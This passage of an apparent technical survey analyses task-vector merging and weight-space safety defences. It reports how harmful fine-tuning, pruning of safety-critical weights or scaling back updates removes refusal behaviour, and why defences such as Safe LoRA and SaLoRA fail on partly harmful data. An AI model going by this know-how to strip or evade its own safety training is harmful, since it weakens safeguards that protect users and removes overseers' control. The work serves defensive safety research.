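The two angles are related in the special case where fine-tuning on A is a single gradient step with learning rate η. Then τ_A = −η∇L_A, where L_A is the average loss on A, and adding τ_B to the original model changes L_A by about ∇L_A·τ_B = −(τ_A·τ_B)/η. If the updates are perpendicular, the average loss stays the same to first order, though B's update may improve some answers on A and worsen others.

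Even this link disappears at the end of training, because the gradient of A's loss is then close to zero, and so is the first-order change in the average loss for every τ_B. The remaining change is about ½ τ_BᵀHτ_B, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss and measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The damage therefore depends on how far B's update moves along the steep directions, which were the ten constraint directions in the problem with sums.

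A single weight matrix shows how perpendicular updates can interfere. Let A's update be u xᵀ and B's be v yᵀ, with all four vectors of length 1. The first detects the input direction x and writes u to the output. The second detects y and writes v. As with one-component LoRA updates, the cosine is the product (u·v)(x·y), so it is zero if u and v are perpendicular. But on the input x, the merged matrix adds

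u + (x·y)v

If x·y = 0.9, B's update has 90% of its full strength on A's input. Suppose x represents a question about medicines, y a request to make a poison, u giving a dose, and v refusing. B's update then pushes the merged model strongly towards refusing an innocent medical question, even though the two updates are exactly orthogonal.

If x and y are instead perpendicular and u equals v, the cosine is again zero, but B's update has no effect on x. We therefore cannot use the cosine to distinguish this harmless merge from the harmful one.

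A large cosine between two updates can also be harmless. In *Flat oceans* (2026), Lanzillotta and Hofmann prove that weight changes of any size along input directions absent from a dataset leave a network's outputs on that dataset unchanged. Two updates could have a large cosine because they share a large component of this kind, yet not affect each other's tasks.

### TIES and DARE

Several merging methods edit the updates before combining them, to reduce interference. TIES discards the smallest changes in each update, chooses a majority sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three updates change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, a plain average gives 0.17 and TIES gives 0.3. DARE deletes entries of each update at random and scales up the rest, so the expected change to each weight stays the same.

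TIES treats opposite signs as conflict. If the entries of two updates follow a zero-mean normal distribution with correlation c (the cosine between the updates), their signs differ at a fraction arccos(c)/π of the weights. This is 50% when the cosine is 0 and 48% when it is 0.05, so near-orthogonal updates conflict at about half of all weights by TIES's standard.

DARE also makes updates more nearly orthogonal without reducing their expected first-order interference. Suppose it deletes 90% of the entries of two updates independently and multiplies the rest by ten. The expected inner product does not change, but each update becomes about √10 times as long, so a cosine of 0.05 falls to about 0.005. The expected value of the interference term ∇f(x)·τ_B is also unchanged, and the deletions add noise.

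In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged models fine-tuned on eight language tasks. The table gives the average percentage of single-task accuracy that each merge lost.

| Starting model | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 31.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4 | 26.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.0 | 18.6 | 31.9 |
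| T5-XL | 20.0 | 19.3 | 21.2 |

Neither method reliably beat plain averaging. The losses varied far more between tasks than between methods. They barely correlated with measures of conflict between weights, including the cosine, but correlated strongly with the mismatch between the models' hidden states, which are their activations on the same text. This makes sense geometrically, because if two models represent a text at points a distance Δ apart, any merged representation must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. But measuring outputs may not solve the problem, since *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that output-side measures of interference do not track collapse.

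TIES does help with some badly damaged merges. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged two 7-billion-parameter models, one for mathematics and one for coding. Before merging, the models scored 84% and 82% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A plain average of the two scored 22%, while a TIES merge scored 67%.

Sign conflict does not seem to explain such failures. Lee and colleagues examined 22 merges, seven of them destructive, and found that measures of sign conflict were anti-predictive. A score based on the variance between updates flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the fifteen harmless ones. With the threshold fixed in advance, it then correctly predicted 12 of 14 new outcomes.

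For nearly perpendicular updates, this score depends mostly on their length. It is proportional to λ√(I/K), where K is the number of updates and I is their variance at each weight, averaged over the weights. For two updates of length L with cosine c, I is proportional to L²(1 − c)/2. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers the score by only about 5%, while doubling the length of both updates doubles it. Lee and colleagues pushed a harmless pair of models over the threshold by training them further at a higher learning rate, and their plain average collapsed as predicted.

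### Methods that enforce orthogonality

OrthoReg, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, tries to make updates more orthogonal during training. It adds the following penalty to the loss, summed over the layers:

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here ΔW is the update to one matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of each update to be perpendicular to one another and to have length 1. The researchers argue that it also makes different tasks' updates closer to perpendicular, even though it does not refer to any other task, and the cosines they measured between those updates did fall.

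On the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg raised the accuracy of an eight-task merge from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the share of single-task accuracy that the merged model retained rose from 89.2% to 100.1%. On the smallest model, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the retained share rose from 77.6% to 93.9%. Subtraction also generally became more effective.

Much of the rise in the share of single-task accuracy kept after merging came from weaker single-task models. Dividing merged accuracy by the share kept gives a rough single-task accuracy, which fell from about 94% to 88% for the largest model and from about 91% to 78% for the smallest. Merged accuracy did rise by three or four points, but the penalty changes the length of the updates as well as their angles. An experiment that controlled only their length would show how much of the gain comes from orthogonality.

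The theory behind OrthoReg has a gap at the same point. Liu and colleagues derive the interference term ∇f(x)·τ_B, then replace the angle between ∇f(x) and τ_B with the angle between τ_A and τ_B, arguing that ∇f(x) and τ_A point in similar directions. This is safe only if ∇f(x) and τ_A are almost parallel. If their cosine is 0.5, an update exactly perpendicular to τ_A can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87 with ∇f(x).

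Making the singular directions of different tasks' updates perpendicular has produced larger gains. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) compared merging methods on the eight CLIP tasks with the smallest model. TSV, which makes these directions perpendicular, scored 85.8%, compared with 71.1% for plain task arithmetic, 74.8% for TIES and 92.8% for separate models.

This fits the single-matrix example, because TSV separates the input directions and not just the updates as a whole. When x·y = 0.9, making the two input directions perpendicular in the most even way reduces B's response to A's input from 0.9 to 0.53, which is still substantial interference. It also reduces A's response to its own input from 1 to 0.85.

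Results for merging LoRA updates seem to conflict. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged accuracy on image tasks dropped significantly when the researchers made LoRA updates less orthogonal. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from strictly enforcing orthogonality. They trained LoRA updates for 30 visual concepts in an image generator and combined them in pairs. Their method randomly assigns each of a layer's output numbers to at most one of the updates, so the two contributions are exactly perpendicular for every input. This is a stricter condition than making the updates themselves perpendicular.

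They compared this method with plain addition and with random deletion that did not enforce orthogonality. All three produced images with similar content. Evaluators preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of comparisons, mainly because its images looked better. They preferred the orthogonal version to random deletion in only 52.7% of comparisons, and this is the test that isolates the effect of orthogonality.

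Both findings can be right. Strong alignment between updates can damage a merge, while making near-perpendicular updates exactly perpendicular may not help. Most separately trained updates are already near-perpendicular, so the cosine between them explains little about how well they merge.

### Related and conflicting tasks

Some merges work better when the updates are not orthogonal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, tested this with coloured digits that a model had to classify as odd or even. In aligned tasks, colour predicted the answer in the same way in both datasets. In contradictory tasks, the colours were reversed between the datasets, and in irrelevant tasks, colour was informative in only one. The researchers kept task 1's update at full strength and varied the scale of task 2's.

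| Relation between the tasks | Adding: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 | Removing task 2: accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% and 88.4% | 95.0% and 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6% and 92.5% | 95.2% and 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5% and 62.5% | 94.2% and 5.0% |

Aligned tasks merged best, because each update helped with the other task. But task 2 could not be removed without harming task 1, so the best scale for removal was 0, meaning no subtraction at all. Contradictory tasks merged badly, but removal worked so well that the model gave the wrong answer 95% of the time. Only the irrelevant tasks were suited to both merging and removal.

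Li, Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for a one-layer, single-head transformer. If α is the correlation between the tasks, adding the second update with scale λ succeeds when λ is at least 1 − α plus a small constant. The more correlated the tasks are, the smaller λ can be. However, α compares what the model is trained to do on each task, and in a deep network it may differ from the cosine between the updates.

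A broader comparison also favours measures that involve the tasks' gradients. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) merged 190 pairs of CLIP models with five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measures. No single measure, including the cosine, was a good enough predictor. Measures of gradient alignment were the most consistent signals across methods, as one would expect from the first-order formula. Weighted combinations of all the measures had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with merged accuracy, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

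### A straight path between two fine-tunes

Merging two models trained on the same task is a different kind of test. Take the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of the two models and measure the loss at points between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. A rise in loss along that line is called a loss barrier. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), two models are usually linearly connected only if they share the early part of their training or if researchers reorder the neurons of one to match the other. Fine-tunes of one checkpoint meet the first condition, so a low-loss path between them is unsurprising.

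Some models fine-tuned on the same task do have barriers between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned on three tasks. On each task the models formed clusters, with low-loss paths within a cluster and large barriers between clusters. Tests on diagnostic datasets showed that models in different clusters generalised differently. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a similar pattern in image models. Fine-tuned models with a barrier to the original model responded differently from it when the researchers altered the cues in an image.

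A barrier is therefore useful evidence that two fine-tunes work differently, but a low-loss path is much weaker evidence that they work alike. The midpoint test of Nikolich and colleagues has the same limitation. In the two-layer example, the total refusal signal stays constant along the straight path between updates P and Q because the first layer supplies part of it and the second supplies the rest.

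The path also provides little evidence about inputs outside the test data. In small networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found large regions of weight space in which outputs on a given dataset are constant or nearly constant. Two models in such a region give the same answers on that dataset but can differ on other inputs. For example, a flat path measured on harmful requests in English would not show that both models refuse the same requests in another language.

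The original model's loss also affects how to interpret the midpoint between two fine-tuned models. If the two updates are perpendicular and equally long, the midpoint is only about 71% as far from the original model as either fine-tuned model is. When the original already performs well, the midpoint may perform well just because it is close to the original.

### Merging models that refuse

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest safety test so far in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fully fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in two ways, once to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and once to refuse harmful requests disguised as innocent ones. The two updates had a cosine of 0.011, compared with about 0.00003 expected by chance if their directions were isotropic. The merges weighted the two updates equally.

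| Model | Correct grades | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model kept the refusal behaviour and lost the grading behaviour, although the two updates were 89.4 degrees apart. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the refusal update. The refusal run had about 29 times as many examples as the grading run, and its update was four to five times as long in every layer. When the two updates had opposite signs for a parameter, TIES merging kept the refusal update's sign 73.5% of the time.

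To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading model. The plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its refusal rate fell to 58.8%. Only DARE with TIES departed from this pattern, grading 20.0% of prompts correctly and refusing 29.2% of attacks. The amount of training data clearly matters, but equalising it did not restore grading accuracy.

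Two other explanations are worth testing. Averaging halves both updates, and half of the grading update might be too weak even on its own. Running the halved update alone would show how much of the loss comes from interference. The two behaviours also compete for the same reply. Random grading would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the merged model often gave no valid grade, perhaps because it refused. This resembles the matrix example, in which similar inputs activate two updates that write different outputs.

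Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each behaviour needs. Grading needed 76 of the model's 104 heads and refusal needed 63, with 46 in common. Two random sets of those sizes would share 46 on average, so the overlap is not evidence of a shared mechanism. After merging, between 49% and 65% of the grading heads were still necessary to the model, yet grading had failed, which suggests that a head can stay in use while its computation changes.

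Other safety results are mixed. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), as cited by Choudhary and colleagues, found that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that standard merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and avoiding excessive refusals. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merges of preference-trained models that often scored better on overall preference measures than either model alone.

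Scaling down a single update can weaken safety even when no second task interferes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes moving two instruction-tuned models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, back towards their base models in steps. Scores on a test of toxic text fell to between 43% and 60%, about the base models' level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for the smaller model. The base models already had this knowledge, so shrinking the update removed restraint without adding capability.

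### What a merge can show about mechanisms

A failed merge does not show that two models use different mechanisms. The mathematics RL models that Wu and colleagues merged lost accuracy, but merging can also fail because the updates are too large, because averaging weakens both, or because they train different replies to the same prompt. A successful merge does not show whether the mechanisms are the same either, since separate mechanisms can coexist and the effects of shared ones can add up.

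Subtracting one run's update from another run's model is more informative. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse in two runs with different seeds, then subtracts the second run's update from the first run's model. If refusal drops to its original level while other abilities survive, both updates probably act on the same internal signal, even if their cosine similarity is close to zero. If refusal persists, the first run may rely on a different mechanism. The developer would need to compare the result with two controls, one subtracting a random update of the same size and the other subtracting an update from unrelated training. Developers could run the same test on updates that produce different kinds of emergent misalignment.

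Even a successful subtraction would not show where the signal comes from. In the two-layer example, P almost cancels Q even though they change different layers. Finding the components responsible requires a transplant like the one Haseeb and Tahir performed.

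## Adding, removing and projecting safety updates in weight space

Developers would like to know which weight directions to protect so that a model's refusals survive later fine-tuning. Several defences assume that a small set of weight directions, called a safety subspace, carries safety behaviour and little else. They also assume that developers can find this subspace by comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one, or by recording the model's activations on harmful requests.

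### The case for localised safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) provided early support in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored parts of the Llama 2 chat models by their importance for refusing harmful requests and for general tasks. The parts that mattered only for refusal made up about 3% of the individual weights, or about 2.5% of the directions within the weight matrices. When these parts were removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but kept most of their general ability.

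Wei and colleagues found the small region only after excluding everything that general tasks needed. The parts most important for refusal overall were also important for general ability. Freezing the safety-critical weights protected refusal only against very light fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the original mechanism. This fits the evidence from intrinsic dimension that one behaviour has many nearly perpendicular solutions. *Safety Anchor* (2026) also reports that models can learn harmful behaviour in many nearly orthogonal weight subspaces. A model's present refusals can therefore depend on one region even though training can also change them through other weights.

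### Two opposite projections

Projection splits an update into a part inside a chosen subspace and a part outside it. If the columns of U are k perpendicular output directions of length 1, then

P = UUᵀ, part inside = PΔW, part outside = (I − P)ΔW

Suppose U holds the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and one column of the update is (1, 0). The part of the column inside the span of U is (0.36, 0.48), which has 36% of the column's squared length. The part outside is (0.64, −0.48).

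Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the inside part. For each layer they compute V, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's, usually from the published chat and base versions. They then replace the LoRA update ΔW with ĈΔW, where

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

They do this only in layers where the cosine between ΔW and its projection falls below a threshold. They hypothesize that updates weaken safety when they depart from V.

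Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.06. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed the same examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Projecting seven layers, about 11% of those with LoRA updates, cut harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.30 and lowered the summarisation score only from 50.7% to 49.8%.

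However, the algebra does not support this explanation. The update −V would exactly undo alignment, yet it lies entirely inside the subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and no update changes. Hsu and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B's query and value matrices, which are square, and real weight differences almost always have full rank, so V would normally be invertible. The exact formula did reduce harmfulness in their test, to 1.18, probably because of numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix.

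The best result on the harmful examples came from a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the length of V. It multiplies the part of the update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is that direction's strength, so it is not a true projection. With n output directions, the average multiplier is ‖V‖/n. If V had length 4 and 4,096 output directions, the average would be about 0.001, and the formula would almost delete the update.

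The scores fit that explanation. With every layer projected, the model answered 3.03% of harmful requests and scored 6.34 for conversation quality, compared with 3.03% and 6.31 before fine-tuning. Deleting the updates would have given exactly the original model's scores. The dialogue experiment is better evidence that the harm was concentrated in some layers, but it needs two controls, one that deletes the update in the same seven layers and one that deletes it in seven random layers.

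*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the part of the update that lies outside the safety-related directions. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and finds the 32 strongest directions in each adapted matrix's outputs. During fine-tuning, a fixed matrix I − UUᵀ, where U contains those directions, stops the LoRA update from writing to them. After training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 23.7% of test prompts with plain LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. On eight reasoning tasks, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% and LoRA 59.2%, but SaLoRA did worse than LoRA when SaLoRA's special starting values were removed.

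SaLoRA blocks fewer than 1% of the output directions in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, so its effect is harder to explain by the update simply being smaller. But the directions with the strongest activations on harmful prompts may also be strong on any other prompt. Building U from harmless prompts would test whether the blocked directions are related to safety.

### Testing alignment directions against random ones

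In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran controls of this kind on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the update from each base model to its aligned version and ranked its output directions by strength. They then fully fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and had another language model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5.

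The first experiment kept only the part of each new update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. One control used a random selection of the alignment update's own directions, and another used directions from a random matrix. All three sets of directions kept about the same share of the new update's squared length, and that share rose in proportion to the number of directions. So neither the useful nor the harmful updates were concentrated in the strongest alignment directions.

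The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows how much of each update's full effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The percentages are calculated from their published scores, with the aligned model as 0% and the fully fine-tuned model as 100%.

| Model | Maths gain, strongest directions | Maths gain, random selection | Harm increase, strongest directions | Harm increase, random selection |
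|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the smallest Qwen model, the strongest alignment directions raised both GSM8K accuracy and harmfulness about twice as much as a random selection did. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47% to 61% and the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.09. Accuracy was 53% and harmfulness 1.80 with the strongest quarter of directions, compared with 50% and 1.66 with a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

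The strongest directions increased harm more than the random ones in all five models, and in four of them this gap was larger than the gap for mathematics. That could be a weak sign of specificity. But some accuracy gains were only 7 to 11 percentage points, so rounding and run-to-run variation matter, and accuracy and harmfulness may respond differently to a partial update.

The number format could also have affected the measurements. The researchers loaded their models in bf16, the format in which Altaf found that most weights never changed during fine-tuning. If training also stored the weights in bf16, rounding would have affected the updates and could have made their directions look more random. Rounding might also explain why keeping 99% of random directions preserved only 64% of the maths gain in the smallest Qwen model.

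The second experiment tested whether a developer could remove the harmful part of an update trained on mixed data. The researchers deleted the update's components along the strongest alignment directions and compared the result with random deletions. Harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases, but the targeted deletions reduced mathematics accuracy faster.

Finally, they compared the subspaces that hold most of each update's squared length. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful subspaces did not overlap most in any layer of any model. The harmful subspace overlapped more with the useful one than with the alignment one. We might expect the alignment and harmful subspaces to overlap most if the two kinds of training acted on a common safety mechanism in opposite ways.

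Shared training conditions may explain part of this result. The useful and harmful runs started from the same aligned checkpoint and used the same settings, while the alignment update started from the base model. In a second comparison, the researchers trained some base models only on safe answers, then fine-tuned the resulting models on mathematics or harmful data. The useful update overlapped most with the safety update. Shared training conditions can't explain this as easily, because the two updates started from different weights.

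The results held when the researchers used DPO for safety training and when they projected one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, projection did not reduce general knowledge or make the models refuse harmless requests, so neither problem explains the harmfulness scores.

### How far the negative result reaches

Subspace overlap ignores sign, so a harmful update that reversed alignment would still overlap highly with the alignment update. Ignoring sign therefore doesn't account for the evidence against a shared safety subspace. It matters more for the large overlap between useful and harmful updates, which could change the weights in opposite directions along the same axes.

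Projection has the same limitation. If a direction controlled refusal, harmful training could push the model backwards along it, and keeping that direction would preserve the harm. So if a safety subspace exists, we should expect alignment directions to preserve harm. The evidence against such a subspace is that the same directions often preserve mathematical ability as well.

The projections also act only on the output side of each matrix. If one update writes a signal when a user asks for poison and another writes the same signal when a user asks about medicine, an output projection treats them identically, although only the first concerns safety. A small safety mechanism could consist of particular connections between inputs and outputs, and a test that keeps or removes a quarter of all output directions might miss it.

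Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces and accept that activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, can control refusal in a fixed model. They argue that such local control does not show that a stable subspace carries only safety and survives further training. However, their activation tests cannot rule out a refusal direction. If the activations for harmful prompts lie at one end of a line and those for harmless prompts at the other, the two groups span the same line but are still easy to separate.

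*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) defends the idea of a separable safety subspace. It argues that this subspace is hard to recover from ordinary activations because each direction mixes several meanings. It proposes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large set. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this method can make the error in the recovered subspace arbitrarily small, while the error of direct methods stays above a fixed minimum. The proof assumes that safety features are separate in this form, which experiments still have to establish.

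*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that refusal training with LoRA produces an update nearly orthogonal to the model's main directions. The largest similarity between individual directions was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. If the comparison uses input directions, as the notation suggests, LoRA's random A matrix could produce this result on its own, so the low similarity may be due to LoRA rather than refusal training. For two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is about 0.04.

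### Restoring refusal by addition

A developer may be able to restore safety without identifying a subspace. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector to a model that has lost some of its refusals:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ(θ_aligned − θ_unaligned)

As θ_unaligned, they used a copy of the aligned model that they had trained to comply with harmful requests. They did not use the base model because alignment training also teaches helpfulness, so the difference would contain both helpfulness and safety. The retrained copy kept most of its helpfulness, so its difference from the aligned model should mainly reflect safety. Adding this difference amounts to subtracting a harmful fine-tuning update, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted an update trained on toxic comments.

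The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They used one safety vector per training method for all five models, with γ = 0.5. On their own set of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 33.6% to 13.2% after LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% in the original model. Average task performance dropped by 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The vector also reduced unsafe answers in Vietnamese after LoRA, from 53.6% to 27.4%.

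RESTA's derivation assumes that each fine-tuning update contains a component opposite to the safety vector, which adding the vector cancels. The results could also occur without this cancellation, if each update weakens refusal in one way and the safety vector strengthens it in another. On one benchmark, the repaired models gave fewer unsafe answers than the original, which suggests that the vector adds new caution as well as restoring what was lost. Measuring the cosine between the safety vector and each fine-tuning update would help test the assumed cancellation.

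### Later comparisons

More recent tests show that these defences depend heavily on the model and data. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Their own method, CSULoRA, estimates input and output subspaces from the difference between the aligned and base weights. It keeps the part of an update that lies in both subspaces and shrinks the rest, more strongly for parts that dominate the update.

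| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: instructions followed | Llama 3.2 3B: harmful requests not refused | Gemma 3 4B: instructions followed | Gemma 3 4B: harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
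| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA worked only on Gemma, and SaLoRA helped only on Llama. RESTA restored refusal on both models but left them worse at following instructions than before fine-tuning. The researchers ran the other methods with default settings and one seed, so better tuning might change the ranking.

Safe LoRA is sensitive to its settings. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 for their dialogue experiment, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that this value affected very few layers in their models. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 0.85 to 0.95, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. *Dialectics of Alignment* also reports that the method needs a strongly aligned reference model, but in *SafeMERGE*, changing the reference model for Qwen2 left most projections the same. If safety had a clear boundary in weight space,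 we would expect one threshold to work more widely.

The amount of harmful data also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after benign fine-tuning with SaLoRA and 95% after ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks succeeded against SaLoRA 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 94% to 96% for LoRA. Blocking a subspace can therefore limit accidental damage but still fail when the model is trained directly to give harmful answers.

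CSULoRA gives the best results in the table, but they do not show that its subspace contains only safety-related directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use the strongest directions of the alignment update as a proxy for those relevant to alignment, and alignment training teaches helpfulness as well as safety. A defence can also reduce harm just by weakening an update, if harmful behaviour fades faster than useful behaviour. In the mixed-data experiment of Ponkshe and colleagues, a random half of the directions preserved 50% of the maths gain in Llama 2 7B but only 31% of the harm increase. In Qwen2.5 7B, it preserved 14% of the maths gain and 27% of the harm increase, so weakening an update does not always favour safety. Evaluations should compare each defence with shrinking the whole update uniformly, by an amount that preserves as much useful learning as the defence does.

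### Contrastive weight steering

Comparing an aligned model with a harmful one leaves everything that harmful fine-tuning changed in the safety vector, including the effects of fine-tuning in general. Fierro and Roger (2025) try to remove those effects by training two models in opposite directions. For a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, they ask a model to answer simple questions with a system prompt that requests the trait. They collect a second set of answers with a prompt that requests its opposite. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without the system prompts, and subtract:

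w = θ₊ − θ₋

Because both copies start from the same weights, w is also the difference between their updates. Adding a multiple of w to a model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Fierro and Roger call this contrastive weight steering.

To see what the subtraction cancels, suppose the updates are

τ₊ = c + s + n₊ and τ₋ = c − s + n₋

Here c is what the two runs share, such as the format of the answers, s is the trait, and n₊ and n₋ are independent variation. The difference is 2s + n₊ − n₋, so c disappears and s doubles. Suppose all these parts are perpendicular, with c and s each making up 30% of an update's squared length and independent variation the other 40%. The cosine between the updates is then 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, even though both contain c and they contain s with opposite signs. The trait makes up 60% of the squared length of w, twice its share in either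 update.

Subtraction does not cancel the independent variation. If c and s each made up 1% of the squared length, the trait's share of w would still be only 2%. Steering could still work if most of the variation lay in directions that barely affect the model's outputs, like the free directions in the problem with ten sums. Averaging several pairs of runs with different seeds would reduce the variation.

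Fierro and Roger found that weight steering generalised further than activation steering on sycophancy tests unlike the training data, particularly in changing the content of answers and not just their tone. When they steered models towards malicious behaviour, activation steering transferred less well to direct multiple-choice answers about ethical decisions and produced more mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its final answer.

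In an experiment closer to protecting refusal, the researchers trained a model never to refuse mathematics problems, then tested it on harmful questions written in the same style. They had only a narrow set of flagrantly harmful requests with which to build a remedy. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering with the same data failed. Mixing the refusal examples into training also generalised surprisingly well.

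These experiments used fairly simple tasks and only one form of activation steering. The tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

The same vectors can help detect emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine between a vector for malicious behaviour and the updates from fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, updates from datasets that cause emergent misalignment had higher cosines than updates from control datasets. A developer could therefore flag a suspicious update without finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves. The method worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

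Comparing an update with the reference vector is a better use of the cosine than asking whether two updates are nearly perpendicular. The reference vector has a known effect on behaviour, and the control runs provide a baseline, so even a small cosine can be informative. However, a low cosine would not rule out misbehaviour, which might rely on weight changes that the reference vector does not contain.

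### Changing a behaviour without isolating it

The angle between two updates describes only how they are arranged, so measuring their effects requires interventions. RESTA and weight steering show that a single weight change can strengthen refusal in models fine-tuned on quite different data. Refusal is therefore separable in the limited sense that developers can adjust it and often keep much of what else the model has learned. The drop in performance ranges from small in the original RESTA tests to more than 16 percentage points below ordinary LoRA on the newer models.

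To isolate refusal, a protected subspace would have to include every direction in which training could weaken refusal and leave out most directions that useful learning needs. The freezing experiments of Wei and colleagues and the failures of SaLoRA on partly harmful data suggest that existing methods miss some of the directions that weaken refusal. The projections of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that the strongest alignment directions include too many that useful learning needs. The relevant directions may also shift as training changes the model.

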